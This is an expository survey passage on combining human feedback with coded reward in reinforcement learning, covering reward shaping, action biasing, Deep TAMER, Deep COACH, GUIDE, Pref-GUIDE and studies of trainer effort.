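$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum *telescopes*. Each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, so these terms cancel. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first remaining term shrinks to nothing as $N$ grows. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't influence because it is already in $s_0$. For any policy, then,

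$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q'$ is the action value with the bonus. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action remains the best.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, note that the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish if an episode stops at step $N$. An agent might then choose a pit over the water because the pit has a higher potential. Setting the potential of every ending to 0 removes the term.

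Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, because a bonus of any other form could change the best policy in some environment.

The guarantee covers the policy the agent eventually learns, but not how long learning takes. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a fixed potential has the same effect on Q-learning as starting the action values at $\Phi(s)$ and giving no bonus. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at how good each state is. For example, in a test on a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. A bad guess can make the agent take far longer to find the goal.

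### Can human reward meet the condition?

Human reward is generally not potential-based. Without discounting, potential-based bonuses add up to 0 around any loop, but most of the reward models from the maze experiment contained a positive circuit, which is a loop whose rewards add up to more than 0.

Knox and Stone tried converting human reward into a potential by setting $\Phi(s)$ to the highest predicted reward for any action in state $s$. This had the least effect of the eight ways they tested to combine the two signals. They suggest that human reward mostly indicates which action is better in a given state, not which state is better to be in. For instance, a trainer who gives 1 point for the right action everywhere produces a potential of 1 everywhere, so the undiscounted bonus is always 0. It's also possible that these trainers had adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use comparisons between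 states.

Later researchers let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, but taking differences can still cancel out the advice. If an expert recommends the same action in two successive states and gives both a potential of 1, the bonus between them is 0. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a solution in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent learns a changing potential alongside its ordinary values, so that the differences come to match the advice on average. They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid, with advice that rewarded every move right or down, towards the goal. An agent that added the advice directly to its reward got worse with practice, because it found a loop it could repeat for reward. With the learned potential, the same advice sped up learning.

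Harutyunyan and colleagues believed their method also preserved the best policy if the potential started at 0. Behboudian and colleagues, who included Harutyunyan, later found an error in the proof. The correction an agent needs depends on the current potential, not the initial one. On a two-by-two grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal, the original method never settled on the best route. The corrected method did, but it learned more slowly with good advice than with none.

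### Influencing the choice instead of the reward

Knox and Stone had more success when they did not change the coded reward. Their 2010 experiments were *sequential*, meaning that a person first trained a TAMER agent, and a new agent then learned Mountain Car from the coded reward with help from the first agent's finished model of human reward. They used two of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' models, the best one and one of middling quality. They ran each technique at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run.

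Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, took the four most successful techniques and tested them on a second task as well. In *cart pole*, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it, and earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained the reward model for this task. A technique fully succeeded if it beat both Sarsa(λ), learning from coded reward alone, and the original TAMER policy, in total reward over the run and in performance at the end:

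| Technique | What the agent does with $\hat{H}$ | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds $\beta\hat{H}$ to the coded reward | Beat Sarsa(λ), but beat TAMER only at the end | No significant difference from Sarsa(λ) |
| Q augmentation | Adds $\beta\hat{H}$ to the action values, both to choose and to learn | Beat Sarsa(λ), but beat TAMER only at the end | Full success, but significantly worse than the two below |
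| Action biasing | Adds $\beta\hat{H}$ to the action values only when choosing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's preferred action with probability $\beta$ | Full success | Full success |

These results use the best weight Knox and Stone found for each technique, which a designer wouldn't know beforehand, so they also compared performance across a range of weights. Action biasing and control sharing again performed best, and neither was clearly better than the other.

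Knox and Stone dropped four of the techniques from 2010. One was the conversion to a potential. Another trained the initial action values to match the human reward model, which helped a little. Of the two worst, one gave the agent $\hat{H}$ as an extra feature, and the other gave it an extra action that meant "do what TAMER would do". Knox and Stone suspect that both failed partly because they changed a learning model whose settings had been tuned for its original form.

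To see why it matters where human reward enters, suppose a Mountain Car agent is rolling right. The coded reward is −1 per step, and the agent wrongly estimates that pushing right is worth −110 and pushing left −108. The model of human reward predicts 1 for pushing right and −1 for pushing left, and its predictions are given a weight of 10.

With action biasing, the agent compares −100 with −118 and pushes right. If the value of the next step is −105, the new evidence for the value of pushing right is −1 − 105 = −106, so the agent's estimate rises from −110 towards −106. The human model influences which action the agent takes, but the agent learns from the coded reward alone.

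With reward shaping, the agent compares −110 with −108 and pushes left, because the bonus arrives only after it acts. When it eventually tries pushing right, it receives −1 + 10 = 9, and its evidence becomes 9 − 105 = −96, which no longer measures the time to the goal. In any loop where the predicted human reward averages above 0.1 per step, the bonus also exceeds the 1 point lost per step, so the agent has a reason never to finish. Even if the designer later reduces the weight, the agent has to unlearn the inflated values.

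Q augmentation lies between the two. It steers the choice of action as action biasing does, but it also changes the learning update, in nearly the same way as a potential that depends on both state and action. Knox and Stone say that a technique does better the more directly it affects action selection, and worse the more it affects the learning update. Two tasks and one learning algorithm are a narrow basis for a general rule, though the mechanism gives good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. Knox and Stone add that researchers had mostly recommended reward shaping, possibly because the name "human reward" leads people to treat it like any other reward.

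The agent's initial values also mattered. Sarsa(λ) on its own did best when all values started at 0, which is optimistic because the agent loses a point at every step. Nearly all the combined methods did better when values started at about −120. When values start at 0, trying an action can only lower its value, so each time the human model steered the agent towards a good action, that action ended up with a lower value than the untried ones. Success on a good route raises the values along it when they start at −120.

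Other methods also act on the choice of action. Advise, for example, multiplies two sets of probabilities. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes DQN-TAMER, which trains a TAMER agent and an ordinary agent in parallel and uses a weighted average of their policies as the final policy. Zhang and colleagues also compare TAMER+RL to a system in which a person blocks catastrophic actions, which amounts to strong punishment without praise. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on Advise, says researchers often consider it more effective to shape behaviour directly than to modify the reward.

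### Controlling a robot arm while judging it

A person who wears a prosthetic limb would have to control and train it at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, tried this with one participant, a healthy 28-year-old man, and a small humanoid robot, Nao. He controlled the robot *myoelectrically*, through electrical signals that an armband recorded from his muscles.

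The robot's right arm made a repeating movement, and the participant flexed and relaxed his wrist in time with it. The learning program saw the muscle signal and the angle of the robot's left elbow, and had to move that elbow to match the right arm. It acted about 33 times a second for 40,000 steps, or roughly 20 minutes. Mathewson and Pilarski compared four rewards:

- a fixed coded reward of 1 when the elbow was within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target, and −0.5 otherwise
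- a graded coded reward, in which the penalty grew with the error
- human reward alone, with one key for 1 and another for −0.5
- the fixed coded reward plus human reward

Human reward alone gave the largest errors. In simulation, the sum of human and coded reward did better than the fixed coded reward, but the graded coded reward did too. Human feedback may therefore have been making up for a crude reward function. The experiment had one participant and few trials on the physical robot, so it suggests that combining the rewards helps but doesn't establish it.

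The method also handicapped the human reward. In the published formula, a key press keeps only 1% of its strength at the next step, 30 milliseconds later. Someone who takes 200 milliseconds to react is judging an action at least six steps in the past, and the program's own record of recent actions fades by 70% per step. Most of the credit therefore went to whatever the arm was doing when the key went down. Mathewson and Pilarski name noise in the feedback and the handling of this decay as possible sources of error. They also report that controlling and judging at the same time took a lot of concentration, and warn that inconsistent feedback added to a coded reward could keep changing the agent's task.

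### When should the trainer's influence fade?

If human reward is only guidance, its influence must eventually shrink so that the agent can correct the trainer's mistakes. For reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, Knox and Stone multiplied the weight on human reward by 0.98 after each episode. The weight falls to half its initial value after about 34 episodes and to 13% after 100. Three of the four techniques that beat Sarsa(λ) in 2010 reduced the weight this way, and none of the four worst techniques did.

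How quickly an agent should stop using advice depends on how good the advice is. Behboudian and colleagues developed a method that adds learned advice to the choice of action and reduces its weight to 0 in equal steps, after which the agent acts only on values learned from the coded reward. On the two-by-two grid, they removed harmful advice over 5 episodes and helpful advice over 50. On the larger grid and cart pole, the best settings for helpful advice were 100 and 200 episodes. They found these settings by trying several, and a designer who doesn't yet know whether the advice is good wouldn't know which to choose. According to Knox and Stone, Sridharan addressed this by giving the human model more weight the more its policy agreed with the one learned from coded reward.

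A fixed schedule also assumes that training is over. Knox and Stone wanted a trainer to be able to step in at any time, so their *simultaneous* version of TAMER+RL gives human reward more weight in situations the trainer has recently covered. For each feature of a state-action pair, the program keeps a trace, $e_i$, between 0 and 1. While the trainer is teaching, the traces of active features rise. At other times, all of them decay. The weight for the current situation is

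$$\beta = c_s\,\frac{\sum_i e_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

where the features $f_i$ are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $c_s$ is the maximum weight. Suppose three neighbouring features have traces of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and $c_s$ is 100. In a situation with feature values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the weight is $100 \times 1.2/1.5 = 80$. If the values are 0, 0.5 and 1, it is 20. The agent follows the trainer closely in the first situation and relies mostly on its own experience in the second.

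One of the researchers trained agents on Mountain Car and cart pole, either from the first episode or after 20 to 25 episodes of learning from coded reward alone. Action biasing and control sharing both outperformed Sarsa(λ) in every condition, and on cart pole even the lowest reward they earned was nearly twice Sarsa(λ)'s. Training from the start worked best over the whole run. Knox and Stone also compared the groups from the moment training began, to see whether the earlier solo learning helped. Agents with prior learning did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. They call this result conclusive, but each condition had only three runs, with an expert trainer.

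Control sharing switches abruptly between two policies, so the agent may make good and bad moves in quick succession. Someone watching live would find these hard to judge separately. Action biasing changes behaviour more gradually and is probably the better default for live training.

Fading out the human reward is the wrong choice if the trainer's preferences are part of the goal. An agent whose trainer wanted a tall Tetris tower would learn to build it and then gradually go back to clearing lines. In their experiment with brain signals, Kim and colleagues tried fixed weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for the human feedback and got the best late performance with 0.7. They suggest starting with a low weight to encourage exploration and then raising it to emphasise what the person prefers, though they didn't test that schedule. A designer has to decide which kind of information the trainer is providing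 before choosing whether to lower or raise the weight.

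## Does the method work with deep networks, and after the trainer leaves?

Most of the agents described so far received a short list of features that a programmer had chosen, such as 22 numbers for Tetris or two for the robot Nexi. Choosing features takes expertise that a trainer isn't supposed to need. A deep neural network can learn its own features from raw images by adjusting many thousands of numbers, called *parameters*, but it usually needs far more data than one person can provide. Deep reinforcement-learning programs typically train on tens of millions of video frames before they play an Atari game well. At 20 frames per second, a trainer would need almost six days to watch even 10 million frames.

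In a 10- to 15-minute session, a trainer gives at most about a thousand signals. A large network can fit so few signals in many ways, most of which would produce wrong predictions for new images. Researchers have therefore reduced what the network must learn from the trainer and used each signal many times. They have also trained networks to imitate a trainer's feedback, so that the agent can keep learning after the trainer leaves.

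### Deep TAMER and the bowling agent

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, taught agents to play the Atari game Bowling from the two latest screens. Each screen has 160 by 160 pixels, so the input is 51,200 numbers. Before any human trainer was involved, the researchers trained an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks, on screens from random play. The *encoder* compresses the screens to 100 numbers, and the *decoder* tries to rebuild the screens from those numbers.

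They then froze the encoder's 76,035 parameters and added a small network that predicts human reward for each of the game's four actions. The trainer's feedback changes only this network's parameters, of which there are about 2,000. The drawback is that an encoder trained this way keeps whatever helps to rebuild the picture, which may not be what the trainer cares about, so it could lose a small but important object.

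The second change concerns delayed feedback. TAMER compares a key press with a weighted average of its predictions for several recent steps. Deep TAMER compares the press with the prediction for each step separately, and minimises

$$w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

where $w$ is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. Suppose the trainer presses +1 and the agent had predicted 2 for one step and 0 for another, with equal weights. TAMER's average is already correct, so it learns nothing. Deep TAMER moves both predictions towards 1.

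The researchers assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds were equally likely. At 20 steps per second, each press applies to about 76 steps. They chose this wide interval because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The gamma distribution based on reaction times did so badly in their tests because it gives less than 1% of the credit to anything more than two seconds old.

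The third change was to store and reuse all the feedback, whereas TAMER learns from each signal once. Deep TAMER learns from a new signal immediately, and also updates its predictions every 10 steps using a random sample of stored signals. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so most updates used old feedback.

Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent to play Bowling. They first played two games themselves and practised training for 10 minutes, then trained the agent for 15 minutes. After seven minutes of this session, the agents' average score passed the trainers' own average. By the end, it also exceeded the score of a professional game tester, and six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them.

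This is good evidence that people can teach a skill beyond their own level, though the trainers had played only two games. Bowling also suits the method unusually well, because a program that finds a good throw can repeat it exactly and the trainer sees the result within seconds.

Two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful from the score in Bowling in 15 minutes. According to Warnell and colleagues, such algorithms still fail at the game after 50 to 100 million steps, while a Deep TAMER session lasts about 18,000 steps. Nine people also trained agents with the original linear version of TAMER, and those agents failed.

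Deep TAMER has done much worse at controlling simulated bodies. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it averaged a score of 33 on a walking task, compared with 363 and 931 for two newer methods. All three learned from numerical feedback, so the kind of feedback doesn't explain the difference.

### What Deep COACH changed

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to deep networks. COACH treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. Deep COACH also freezes a pretrained encoder and reuses stored feedback, but the small network on top outputs a policy instead of predicting reward.

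COACH can't easily reuse old feedback, because each signal compares an action with the agent's policy at the time, and that comparison may not apply to the current policy. Deep COACH stores each signal with up to 10 steps that led to it, and records how likely the agent was to take each action at the time. When it replays a step, it multiplies the update by the action's current probability divided by its old one, so an action the agent is now half as likely to take counts half as much.

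The other change makes the agent respond visibly to feedback. Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, since a random mixture of actions would be hard for a trainer to judge. But if that action has a probability of 98%, the trainer may have to punish it many times before the agent does anything else. Arumugam and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the probabilities close together. If three actions have probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31%, a single punishment can change which one is most probable.

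The Deep COACH experiments used two tasks in a square room in the video game Minecraft. In one, the agent had to find a gold block, and in the other, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. The second task is hard to define with a simple coded reward. If each corner earned points, for example, an ordinary agent would learn to stay at one corner and keep collecting them.

Deep COACH agents learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but on the walking task it stopped frequently and got stuck turning left and right. The researchers attribute the turning to signals that come close together, so that the same turn can receive both praise meant for one direction and punishment meant for the other. In some trials of the walking task, Deep TAMER also forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH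 sometimes forgot too, but almost always recovered after a few more updates.

The original COACH did not reliably learn either task when given the same pretrained image features, so good features alone were not enough. Deep COACH differs from COACH in too many ways to tell from this comparison which change mattered most. The evidence is also narrow, because the only trainers were two of the researchers, with five trials of one task and three of the other. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users for later.

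### GUIDE and its stand-in for the trainer

*GUIDE* (2024) tested a much larger group, 50 adults with no training in the algorithm or the tasks. They hovered the mouse over the feedback scale, and the software read the mouse's position at every decision, so it never had to interpret missing feedback. *GUIDE* also replaced the delay density with a fixed shift of 2 seconds for a bowling task and 1 second for two others. The researchers had chosen these delays by running preliminary tests on themselves.

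DDPG, an ordinary deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, adds up human and coded reward over time, with $\gamma = 0.99$. This could create positive circuits, which are loops that earn a positive total reward. They can't occur in two of the tasks, because the agent loses 1 point at each step and the trainer can give at most 1.

While the trainer is present, a second network learns to predict their feedback from the state and action. After 10 minutes the trainer stops, and this network provides the human part of the reward for another 10 minutes. The network is a reward model like TAMER's $\hat{H}$, but a GUIDE agent treats its predictions as one part of the reward it tries to accumulate over time.

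There were three tasks:

- **Bowling:** The agent chose where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction. It earned a point for each pin.
- **Find Treasure:** The agent had up to 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze that it could see only as it explored. The treasure was worth 10 points.
- **Hide-and-Seek:** The agent had to catch another player that moved through a maze according to fixed rules. The rewards were the same as in Find Treasure.

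In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well, but the task was easier than the Atari version used to test Deep TAMER. Three numbers determined a whole roll, and the agent received its score right after it. In the Atari version, the agent acted 20 times per second and had to work out which of many actions had affected the score. Simplifying the actions seems to have removed most of the need for a trainer, which may explain why the result differs from Deep TAMER's.

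Feedback helped much more in the two mazes. GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG without a trainer, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the time. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents also explored the treasure maze faster. This difference later disappeared, which suggests that trainers mainly helped the agents learn sooner that exploring was useful.

The researchers also gave participants six short tests, with tasks such as mentally rotating shapes and reacting to a change of colour. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. The paper reports a significant correlation between test scores and agent performance, but gives its value as 7.522. Since correlations can't exceed 1, the strength of the link is unknown.

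### Where the gains came from

A deep agent trained with human feedback often differs from its competitors in several ways at once, so its advantage may not come from the trainer:

| Comparison | What differs besides chance | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER and Double DQN or A3C | Human feedback replaces the score, and Deep TAMER has a pretrained encoder | Feedback probably made the main difference, since the other algorithms fail even after millions of steps |
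| Deep TAMER and linear TAMER | Network, treatment of delay and reuse of feedback | The changes helped together, but not how much the network contributed |
| GUIDE and DDPG | GUIDE adds human feedback, then predicted feedback | The benefit of feedback when the agent also has a coded reward |
| GUIDE and Deep TAMER | GUIDE has a coded reward, looks ahead and uses a finer feedback scale | Little about any one of these differences |

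GUIDE's success rate was up to 50% higher than that of an improved Deep TAMER, but this is weak evidence that the hovering scale helped. Deep TAMER also ignored the coded reward and valued only the next step, which is a serious handicap in a maze.

The comparison with DDPG is better evidence that the trainers helped, since both agents used the same learning algorithm and coded reward. The researchers also tested a detailed coded reward, which gave points for exploring and for getting closer to the target. They describe it as an upper bound for GUIDE, and agents taught by the 15 highest-scoring trainers approached its performance. The trainers may therefore have been replacing a reward function that an expert could have written, though that is still useful for people who can't write one.

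It is harder to tell how much the stand-in contributed. The researchers checked its predictions on a few examples it hadn't trained on. It gave each step between 0.17 and 0.28 in one that ended at the treasure, and between −0.27 and −0.41 in another where the agent didn't reach it. These predictions look sensible, but a proper test would also include agents that had a trainer for 10 minutes and then continued with the coded reward alone. GUIDE's baselines don't include any, so some of the later improvement may have come from a good start rather than the stand-in.

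*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar comparison to isolate the human contribution. It trains one policy on the task reward and another on the same reward plus a learned human reward, then measures task results and the safety of the robot's movements.

### Scores that drift

A network trained to replace the trainer by predicting their scores learns the trainer's inconsistencies along with their preferences. If the trainer gives the same behaviour 0.6 in the first minute and −0.2 in the ninth, the network will predict a score somewhere between the two.

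Part of this drift happens even when the agent hasn't changed. When Yu and colleagues had people rate the same robot clips twice, ratings changed significantly for 27 of the 45 people who used the numerical scale and 15 of the 45 who had only two options. More people became generous than strict. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the order in which people see examples biases numerical ratings.

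Trainers also have a good reason to change their standards as an agent learns. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), by two of GUIDE's developers, looked for such changes in the stored feedback from GUIDE's 50 participants. The researchers used an image-recognition network to find moments that looked alike but were at least 100 steps apart, and trainers had often scored them very differently. The researchers suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. Lapses of attention could also explain the differences, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

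Drift can even reverse the order of good and bad behaviour. Suppose a trainer becomes stricter while an agent learns to find treasure:

| Time | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | Stands still | 0.2 |
| Minute 1 | Explores a new corridor | 0.5 |
| Minute 9 | Explores a new corridor | −0.2 |
| Minute 9 | Heads for the treasure | 0.3 |

Exploring has an average score of 0.15, and standing still has 0.2. A network that predicted these averages would rate standing still higher, although the trainer preferred exploring when they saw the two together.

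### Turning scores into comparisons

Pref-GUIDE avoids this by comparing only scores that the trainer gave at about the same time. It compares every pair among 10 consecutive scores, which cover 5 seconds. This produces 45 comparisons, though they contain no more information than the scores did. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, it records no preference.

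A reward model, $r$, then learns to predict the comparisons. The probability that the trainer prefers behaviour $A$ to behaviour $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If $A$'s reward is 1 higher than $B$'s, the predicted probability is 73%. In the table above, the program would learn that exploring is better than standing still and that heading for the treasure is better than exploring. The trainer becoming stricter wouldn't matter, because subtracting the same amount from every score in a window doesn't change the comparisons.

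For the same reason, the method doesn't determine the overall level of the reward, and neither do other comparisons of equally long clips. The penalty for each step and the 15-second limit probably reduce the risk of positive circuits in the two mazes.

This version, Pref-GUIDE Individual, builds a separate reward model for each trainer. The researchers took agents and feedback saved from the GUIDE experiment and trained the agents without people for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. Pref-GUIDE Individual did better than GUIDE in all three tasks when it used feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, but slightly worse in Find Treasure when it used feedback from all 50. Comparing nearby scores corrects for slow shifts in a trainer's standard, but it can't help much if the trainer's scores are unreliable from one moment to the next.

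### Pooling trainers by voting

Pref-GUIDE Voting tries to reduce these individual errors. The reward models from all 50 trainers vote on which of two behaviours is better, and their average vote becomes the new label. If 40 of the 50 models rate the first behaviour higher, for example, the label is 0.8. A final reward model learns from these labels, which distinguish a strong consensus from a narrow majority.

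Voting gave the best results in all three tasks, both for the 15 highest-scoring trainers and for all 50. In the two mazes, it outperformed the detailed coded reward. The researchers also tried training one reward model on everyone's comparisons together. This did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the mazes, where people's judgements conflicted more.

The agents in the comparison with GUIDE began this phase with the same earlier training and had the same coded reward, so the difference must have come from how the programs used the stored feedback. But voting also takes much more human effort. For each maze, 50 people gave 10 minutes of feedback each, or more than eight hours in total, while each GUIDE agent learned from one person's 10 minutes. Voting can reuse that feedback for many agents, but someone has to collect new feedback for each task.

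An earlier system, described in *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022), combined trainers' feedback using a model of how much to trust each trainer. Pref-GUIDE instead gives every trainer an equal vote. Trainers with low test scores were on the winning side about as often as those with high scores, so weighting votes by these scores might not have helped.

Voting works best when everyone wants the same thing, as they did here. If one person wants a robot to move slowly and most others prefer speed, voting will treat that person's preference as noise. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) presents a method meant to preserve such differences while learning from occasional, unreliable "good" and "bad" labels. Its tests used programs that imitated users with different preferences and common mistakes, so they don't show whether the method can tell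 real people's preferences from their errors.

### Newer ways to replace the trainer

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) handles noisy ratings differently. Its method, R4, uses the order of the ratings rather than treating them as exact amounts of reward. In a user study, participants often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar coded rewards, but agents trained with R4 still learned faster and scored higher in both tasks than agents trained with an earlier rating-based method. Unlike GUIDE's trainers, these participants rated whole stretches of behaviour.

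Simpler ratings may not reduce the trainer's work. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good-or-bad ratings are quick and easy to give, but that a robot needs more of them because each one contains less information. It proposes having the robot ask for ratings at fixed intervals, and compares the effort this takes with the effort when people decide when to respond.

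Other researchers want to remove the person from the training loop. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fatigue, slow responses and cost limit how long people can supervise a robot. Their system, AutoSERL, aims to provide the benefits of human correction without a supervisor, but it needs a demonstration, so somebody must be able to show the robot the task.

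A stand-in for the trainer can also start with general knowledge instead of one trainer's feedback. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses vision-language models, which process both images and text, to generate rewards while a robot learns. These models can generate rewards for a new task without a prior session with a trainer, but they don't account for a particular trainer's preferences unless someone provides them.

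In *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation*, Zhou, Ao and colleagues (2026) found that rewards from these models often fit a particular robot badly. Their method keeps most of the pretrained model fixed and uses occasional human interventions to adjust its rewards during training. Across six tasks with real robot arms, it reduced human effort by 28.0%. Performance fell 47.6% less when conditions changed after training. Interventions differ from the approval a TAMER trainer gives, so these results don't show that a few key presses could correct the model.

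## Can people who cannot program specify behaviour this way?

In 2009, Knox and Stone expected interactive shaping to let people without technical training teach agents the policies they prefer, "even changing the desired policy if they choose". This is a bigger claim than the one their experiments tested, since the researchers had chosen the goals of both tasks. It rests on four premises:

1. Judging behaviour is easier than performing the task or writing code for it.
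2. One simple interface, such as two keys, works for many tasks.
3. The agent's visible behaviour shows the trainer what still needs correcting.
4. The trainer, and not the designer, decides what counts as correct.

In their 2013 paper on the robot Nexi, Knox and colleagues listed the reusable interface and the visible behaviour as potential advantages over demonstration. They only speculated that giving feedback takes less expertise and mental effort than controlling the robot. Under TAMER's design, the trainer decides what is correct because the agent receives no other evaluation.

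### Is judging easier than doing?

There is good evidence that judging a task takes less expertise than performing it. For example, six of the nine Deep TAMER trainers taught an agent to play Bowling better than they could.

The evidence on mental effort is less favourable. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four ways of teaching with 144 online workers. Half taught a program to label images, and half taught one to land a simulated spacecraft. In the landing task, each worker flew the craft with four keys, gave recorded landings a thumbs up or down, chose the better of two landings, and marked the best part of a landing with a slider. The workers rated their mental effort. As a second measure of effort, they pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, since people react more slowly when their minds are busy.

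Marking the best part took the most mental effort in both tasks. The thumbs and the demonstrations took the least, so approval was easier than some kinds of feedback but not clearly easier than demonstrating. However, demonstrating is easy with four keys, and the result might be different for a robot arm with seven joints. The thumbs were also easier to use than TAMER's keys because each one applied to a whole clip. A live trainer also has to choose the right moment, and that may be more like marking part of a clip.

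Judging saves physical effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who taught a robot by choosing between options rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, while people in an earlier study who moved the robot by hand rated it at 31.7. There was no sign that choosing took more mental effort. Each group had only 12 people, and those who judged chose between options instead of approving or disapproving. In the brain-imaging study of 25 people, Santaniello and colleagues found that participants reported less mental workload when they watched an agent than when they controlled one. But the watchers gave no feedback, so this shows only that watching is easier than controlling.

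The total effort also depends on how many signals the agent needs. *CueLearner* compared right-or-wrong labels with hints such as "more to the left". To get the same benefit, an agent needed about five times as many labels as hints in a billiards task and almost ten times as many in a navigation task. Simulated trainers produced these labels, but the researchers later gave 500 hints themselves in just under 40 minutes. At that pace, 5,000 labels would take more than six hours.

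People may also be more willing to give advice than approval. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) asked 20 people who knew nothing about machine learning to help an agent, ten by judging its actions and ten by recommending actions. Those who recommended actions were more accurate, gave more advice per episode and kept helping for longer, although the researchers had expected judging to take less effort, because the result of an action is already visible and the answer is yes or no. Those who recommended actions also felt that the agent followed their advice better, which may be why they continued.

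Each group had only ten people, so this is modest evidence, but it suggests that asking only for approval wastes some of what a person knows when they know the right action. Recommending one of eight actions conveys three bits of information, compared with one bit for a yes or no.

### What the designer has already decided

Researchers have used much the same two-button interface for Tetris, Mountain Car, cart pole and five behaviours on Nexi. The buttons can stay the same because a programmer adapts everything behind them to the task. For Nexi, these choices limited what a trainer could teach:

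| Designer's choice | Nexi's version | What a trainer couldn't do with the buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Distance and angle to one object | Teach Nexi to keep away from a wall or a pet |
| Actions | Turn left, turn right, move forward, stay still | Teach it to back away |
| Time steps | 1.5 or 2.5 seconds | Teach it to stop partway through a turn |
| Delay model | Feedback refers to behaviour 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier | Take two seconds to judge a movement and still have the right moment credited |

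Knox and Stone acknowledged this limit in 2009, writing that a trainer could teach any behaviour that the agent's "model can represent". Nexi's five behaviours show how varied behaviour can be within such limits. But a trainer who wants a behaviour outside those limits gets no warning. They see only that the agent doesn't learn, and may conclude that they are teaching it badly.

The designer's choice of features can also affect how well the agent learns. In a later Tetris study, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues used 46 features, about twice as many as Knox and Stone. With the ordinary two-key interface, agents cleared an average of 926.5 lines per game after training, compared with about 66 by the third game in Knox and Stone's 2009 study. Trainers in the later study could also spread their training over a week,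 so the features may explain only part of the improvement.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in October 2026, examined 20 studies of robots that learn from people. It found that developers often train a robot in simulation first and then use human feedback to adjust the result. This makes the user's job easier, but the user is then adapting a behaviour that someone else specified.

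### Do trainers know what to correct?

An agent's behaviour shows what it does now, but not how much it has learned or where more feedback would help. Li and colleagues tested whether trainers would do better with more information. They recruited people from more than ten countries to train Tetris agents over the internet, and analysed data from 51 of these trainers. At least eight of the recruits couldn't program.

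One group saw only the game. Another saw the game and a bar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. A third saw the game and a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about each placement. The software measured uncertainty by how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards that had already received feedback.

| | Game only | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
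|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Feedback compared with the first group | – | 1.7 times more | 3.9 times more |
| Lines per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both graphs significantly increased the amount of feedback, but the group that gave the most feedback trained the worst agents. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the uncertainty graph may not have done harm and the performance graph may not have helped. The result still shows that a large increase in feedback need not produce a better agent. Li and colleagues also cite Knox and colleagues' 2012 experiment, where they say misbehaving agents received more feedback but performed worse, though the evidence for the extra feedback is weak.

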